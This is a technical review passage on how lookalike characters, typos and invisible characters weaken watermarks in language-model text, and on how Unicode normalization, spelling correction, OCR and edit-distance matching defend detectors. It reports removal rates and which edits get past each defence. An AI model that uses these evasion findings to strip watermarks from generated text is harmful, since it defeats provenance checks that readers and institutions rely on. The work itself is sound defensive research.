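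In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini ran the green-list detector on 1,000 watermarked passages from OPT-1.3B and 1,000 human ones. They reported the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The correlation was 0.18 when lookalikes replaced 5% of characters, and about zero at 10%. If the detector wrongly flagged no human text, a correlation of 0.18 means it caught about 6% of the watermarked passages.

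Counting by characters explains much of this. A rate of 5% touches about 46 tokens in a 200-token passage, and in the simple model the average score falls just below 4 after 44 lookalikes. But an average that close to 4 would leave nearly half of the passages detectable, not 6%. Randomly chosen characters fall more often in long words, which may split into more pieces, and the software may have used different watermark settings, but neither explanation has been tested.

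The results from Liang and colleagues vary widely even within one benchmark. With typos, the detector caught 79% of green-list texts from OPT, 34% from LLaMA and 22% from Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. With common misspellings on the same Qwen texts, it caught 92%. The difference is probably due to the number of edits, since a typo can go anywhere but only some words have a common misspelling. Their "swap" attack exchanges whole words rather than neighbouring letters, which is easy to miss when comparing tables.

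The studies disagree most sharply about DIP. In Liang and colleagues' test, the detector caught 92% of DIP texts after typos but only 3% of Unbias texts, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the two schemes about equally weak. The most likely cause is a difference in detectors. Liang and colleagues describe a DIP detector that works without the language model and an Unbias detector that compares probabilities from the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison of model probabilities for both schemes. If the detectors do explain the disagreement, a watermark's name is not enough to predict its robustness, and a buyer should ask which detector produced the figures.

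Some newer work on lookalikes tests a different kind of detector, so it doesn't settle these questions. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a trained classifier, which judges text by its style and doesn't look for a watermark. Replacing 5% of characters with lookalikes let 13% of machine-written texts evade the classifier. That figure rose to 41% when 20% of characters were replaced, then levelled off. A green-list detector has no such plateau, because each further edit that breaks up a watermarked token removes more of the evidence it counts.

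## Normalizing text before the watermark is scored

A detector operator can undo many character edits before the tokenizer runs. If normalization restores the model's exact text, the detector recovers the original tokens and the full score. Partial repair helps little, because a word with even one wrong letter still splits into the wrong tokens.

### What each operation repairs

Feng and colleagues normalize text in a fixed order. They remove invisible characters, apply the Unicode conversion NFKC, replace lookalike characters, convert capitals to lower case, and reduce each run of spaces to a single space. Zhang and colleagues also tested two heavier repairs. One is a spelling checker, and the other renders the text as an image and reads the letters back with optical character recognition (OCR).

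| Operation | What it repairs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing invisible characters | Zero-width characters inside words | Any edit with a visible character |
| NFKC | Variant forms of one letter or symbol, such as full-width letters | Lookalikes from another alphabet |
| Replacing lookalikes | Foreign letters listed in the table | Lookalikes missing from the table, and typos |
| Unifying case | Changed capitals | Any change of letter |
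| Unifying spacing | Double spaces, changed line breaks | A space added inside a word or removed between two |
| Spelling correction | Typos, swaps and deletions that leave a non-word | Typos that happen to form another word |
| OCR | Invisible characters and most lookalikes | Typos, and it adds reading errors of its own |

#### NFKC and Cyrillic letters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) treats two characters as equivalent if they represent the same abstract character, even when they look different. NFKC therefore turns the joined "fi" of typeset books into "f" and "i", and a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5. It does not convert a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters that look the same.

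The Unicode Consortium deals with lookalikes in a separate standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), usually called UTS 39. The Unicode tutorial *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization* (Dürst, 2020) also lists "accidental graphical similarities" separately from NFKC. An operator who runs only NFKC has no defence against Cyrillic lookalikes.

#### Lookalike tables

UTS 39 gives each character a prototype, which for the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a". A program swaps every character for its prototype and compares the results, so "paypal" spelled with Cyrillic letters matches the ordinary "paypal".

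The standard was designed for comparing identifiers such as domain names, and it deliberately errs toward matching too much. For example, it maps the digit 1 to the letter "l", so "1945" becomes "l945". This is harmless when both strings are converted the same way, but a watermark detector has to score the tokens the model generated, and the model generated "1945". An operator who normalizes only at detection should therefore leave digits and ordinary Latin letters out of the table.

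The Unicode Consortium also warns that the converted strings can change between Unicode versions, whereas NFKC always gives the same result for characters that both versions include.

Two programs that run the same normalization steps in a different order can produce different tokens from the same text, because NFKC and the UTS 39 table convert some characters differently. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* counts 31 such characters. The long "ſ", for example, becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" under UTS 39.

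#### Typos

Lookalike characters can be mapped back to known originals, but correcting a typo requires guessing the intended word. "Fro" could be "for" or "from", and a checker that only looks for non-words will miss "form" where the model wrote "from". If the guess is wrong, the detector scores a substituted word.

The checker also wrongly alters words that nobody edited. In the earlier 200-token example, 20 typos lower the z-score from 8.5 to 6.5. If a checker restores 16 of those 20 words but wrongly alters 2% of the others, or about four words, eight words are left damaged and the score is about 7.8. On an unedited passage, the same checker would lower the score from 8.5 to about 8.1. Spelling correction is worthwhile at those error rates, but much less so for text full of surnames or technical terms.

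### Where to normalize

The operator can normalize text when the detector receives it. A provider can also compute the seeds from normalized text as the model generates text. Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches using Cocktail, their scheme with a robust signal and a fragile one.

#### A second signal that breaks on purpose

A robust watermark allows forgery, because someone can change a few important words in a watermarked text and the detector will still attribute the whole text to the model. Cocktail's fragile signal is meant to expose such changes.

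For each token, the model adjusts its probabilities in 30 rounds, each with a new green list of about half the vocabulary. If the green tokens have a combined probability of q, the model multiplies each green token's probability by 2 − q and each red token's by 1 − q. These changes cancel out when averaged over all possible lists. Some rounds belong to the robust signal, whose seed uses one preceding token, and the rest to the fragile signal, whose seed uses all the preceding text and so changes after almost any edit.

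The detector calculates a z-score for each signal:

- If both are high, the text is intact.
- If only the robust score is high, someone has changed the text.
- If the robust score is low, the detector reports no watermark.

In one example, nine word changes in a 200-token passage turned a cheerful text about tiki bars into a gloomy one. The robust score fell only slightly, from 11.3 to 10.6, but the fragile score fell from 9.6 to −0.8. Across all tests, Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of tampered texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while no single-signal scheme exceeded 23.1%. An edit near the end of a text can still go undetected because few seeds come after it.

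#### The lookalike test

Feng and colleagues then replaced 30% of eligible characters with lookalikes in text from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. A reader would see no difference, so an ideal detector would classify these texts as intact. To measure how often the detector caught real tampering, the team also made substitutions in 5% of tokens.

| Where normalization happens | Edited texts attributed to the model | Edited texts wrongly called tampered | Real tampering caught |
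|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.6% | 33.6% | 99.8% |
| At detection only | 99.6% | 38.3% | 43.5% |
| At detection and in the seeds | 100.0% | 1.0% | 98.3% |

If the only goal is attribution, normalizing text at detection recovers almost all of the watermark signal lost to these attacks. Operators can add this step to an existing detector and use it on text that models have already written.

For the fragile signal, the model also needs to compute its seeds from normalized text, so that it and the detector start from the same string. If the model writes an ellipsis as a single character, NFKC turns it into three full stops. Without normalization on the model's side, the detector then computes its fragile seeds from a different string than the model used, and every later seed is wrong. The fragile score of an untouched text can drop to the level of chance, so the detector cannot distinguish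 it from a tampered one. This is why detection of tampering fell to 43.5%.

The drawback is that the provider has to change how the model generates text and then keep the normalizer fixed. If a new Unicode version changes the lookalike table, the detector still needs the old table for text generated with it.

The experiment used lookalikes that the normalizer can convert, so it does not show what happens with typos or with characters missing from the table. Feng and colleagues point out that any edit the normalizer misses will register as tampering. This holds only while the robust score stays above its threshold, and a proofreader's correction of a typo would register as tampering too.

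### Can editors always get around normalization?

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" (2023), which introduced the green-list scheme, argued that surface edits should not seriously threaten a carefully built watermark. Normalization would handle lookalike characters, invisible characters and extra spaces, and misspelling many words would ruin the text.

Zhang and colleagues disagree. They argue that for any fixed defence, some kind of edit will get past it. To test this, they combined changes at the same place in a word, such as a typo and a lookalike, and chose combinations that each defence failed to repair. The edits affected at most 10% of tokens, and a stand-in detector guided where they went. The removal rates on LLaMA text were:

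| Defence | Green list | SynthID-Text | Unigram | DIP | Unbias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary guided edits | 42% | 36% | 75% | 90% | 87% | 66% |
| Spelling correction | 43% | 40% | 87% | 89% | 89% | 70% |
| OCR | 50% | 54% | 48% | 95% | 93% | 68% |
| Unicode normalization | 45% | 43% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 67% |
| Deleting anomalous characters | 30% | 33% | 76% | 91% | 86% | 63% |

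The averages of 63% to 70% combine schemes with very different results. DIP and Unbias lost most of their watermarks with every defence, but they lost almost as many without one. At least half of the green-list and SynthID-Text watermarks survived in most tests.

On undefended detectors, the adapted edits removed an average of 74% of watermarks in the spelling and Unicode tests, 73% in the deletion test and 64% in the OCR test. The spelling, Unicode and deletion defences therefore reduced removal by 4 to 10 percentage points, while OCR increased it by 4. According to the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues, average removal under the defences stays above the ordinary 66%, but it was 63% in the deletion test.

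These results show that each of the four tools is weak by itself. They are much less convincing as evidence against normalization in general, mainly because Zhang and colleagues tested the defences one at a time. A word with both a typo and a lookalike character is hard for a spelling checker to correct, but if the detector replaced the lookalike first, only an ordinary typo would remain.

The Unicode defence was also poorly suited to replacing lookalike characters. It used Python's standard `unicodedata` module, which provides conversions such as NFKC but no lookalike table, so it would have left Cyrillic letters unchanged. Deleting anomalous characters removes the lookalike but leaves a misspelled word.

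The table also leaves out ordinary edits against defended detectors, so an operator can't use it to judge how much these tools help against people who run text through a simple lookalike converter and know nothing about the detector. The guided edits relied on a stand-in trained with about 50,000 detector queries, which would not be possible with a private detector.

The general claim is true in a weak sense, since someone who can change anything in a text can remove any watermark. But once a detector reverses the invisible edits, an editor has to find gaps in the lookalike table or make changes that readers can see. In the simple model, it takes 48 typos, or about one in every three words, to bring the 200-token passage below the threshold. This result supports the green-list designers' position for long texts and private detectors. Short texts have less margin, and an editor with access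 to the detector needs fewer typos.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Four of the eight people who developed the adapted edits also worked on the later paper Cocktail, which calls its lookalike attack "ineffective" against normalized seeds.

### What normalization does to legitimate text

A detector can normalize a temporary copy of the text, so the reader's document need not change. But whenever normalization alters something the model wrote, it destroys part of the watermark in that copy and lowers the detection score.

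#### Other languages

Some invisible characters belong in the text. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which an invisible non-joiner distinguishes "a letter" from "names". Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters to display certain words correctly. A detector that strips them all will change tokens in unedited text. UTS 39 describes limited contexts in which programs should allow them. Those rules are for identifiers, but an operator can use them as a starting point for ordinary prose.

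Lookalike tables are riskier still for Cyrillic text. They would turn "сор", the Russian word for litter, into "cop". The Unicode Consortium says one of its checks for lookalike strings is likely to flag many legitimate words in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets is safer, but it misses English-looking words made entirely of Cyrillic letters.

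#### Code, mathematics and names

NFKC turns i⁹ into i9, which changes an exponent into part of a label. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", partly because mathematical notation uses different letter styles to mean different things. In Python, spacing at the start of a line determines what the program does, and `Count` and `count` can be separate variables. Unifying case and spacing erases both distinctions. Spelling correction may replace an unusual surname with a common word.

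Converting capitals only at the detector weakens the watermark even in plain English. A 200-token passage with 20 capitalized words could lose as much of its watermark as from 20 word substitutions, which lowered the score in the running example from 8.5 to 6.8. Unifying case is therefore a bad default when the model did not use normalized seeds.

#### Setting the threshold again

Normalization changes human writing too, so the old detection threshold may no longer give the expected false-positive rate. For example, converting "The" and "the" to one form makes token pairs repeat more often, which makes the scores of unwatermarked text vary more than the z-score formula assumes. The operator should run human text through the same normalizer, set the threshold from the resulting scores, and check it separately for each language and kind of text.

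Feng and colleagues set their robust threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for unwatermarked text. With 500 texts, that percentile depends on about five of them. That sample is enough for a research comparison at 1% false positives, but a university that wants at most one false accusation in 10,000 essays needs a far larger one.

Some operators may prefer to score both the original and the normalized text and keep the higher score. This protects watermarked Persian or Python from faulty normalization, but it gives human-written text two chances to exceed the threshold. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate can reach 2%, so operators have to raise the threshold to keep it at 1%.

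Anyone buying a detector should ask which normalization operations it runs, in what order and with which Unicode version, and whether the model's seeds also use normalized text. Anthropic's short description of Claude's seed leaves it unclear whether that seed does.

### Matching by edit distance

Another approach is to allow for some wrong tokens and look for the closest match, measured by edit distance. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. It suits watermarks that store a specific sequence, which a single extra token can misalign.

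*Look It Up* finds the stored codeword nearest to the bits in a text. In its tests on 200-token passages with 10% of tokens edited, the method handled deleted words and light paraphrasing fairly well, but it recovered the full hidden identifier from just under 60% of texts with inserted words. The tests did not include character edits, but these usually split tokens and so resemble the insertions that the method handled less well.

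Flexible matching also reduces accuracy on unedited text, because a detector that allows for shifts can more easily mistake one codeword for another. With 127-token passages from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, matching by edit distance recovered 61.6% of identifiers, compared with 90.2% for a position-by-position comparison.

Computing time depends on the design. *Look It Up* needs about 76 milliseconds on a GPU to search nearly 17 million 200-bit codewords. *Bileve*, which aligns the text against a long key sequence many times, took 144 seconds per text when Feng and colleagues ran it. Its default of 20 random comparisons is too few to support a 1% false-positive rate, which requires at least 99 and would take about 11 minutes per text.

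Theorists have studied how much editing such schemes could survive. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares watermarks built on pseudorandom codes, which look random without the key but let a detector correct errors. One earlier design tolerates deliberate edits to almost every token, including insertions, but requires the model to have very high entropy. The paper's new constructions work when a fixed share of tokens has one bit of entropy each, the same as a choice between two equally likely words.

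That lower requirement comes with weaker protection. The main guarantee covers random replacements of just under half the tokens, and further assumptions extend it to random deletions. Mazor and colleagues guarantee detection after arbitrary insertions and deletions only when those edits affect a very small share of the text. A typo or lookalike usually adds tokens, so this weakest guarantee is the one that applies to character edits.
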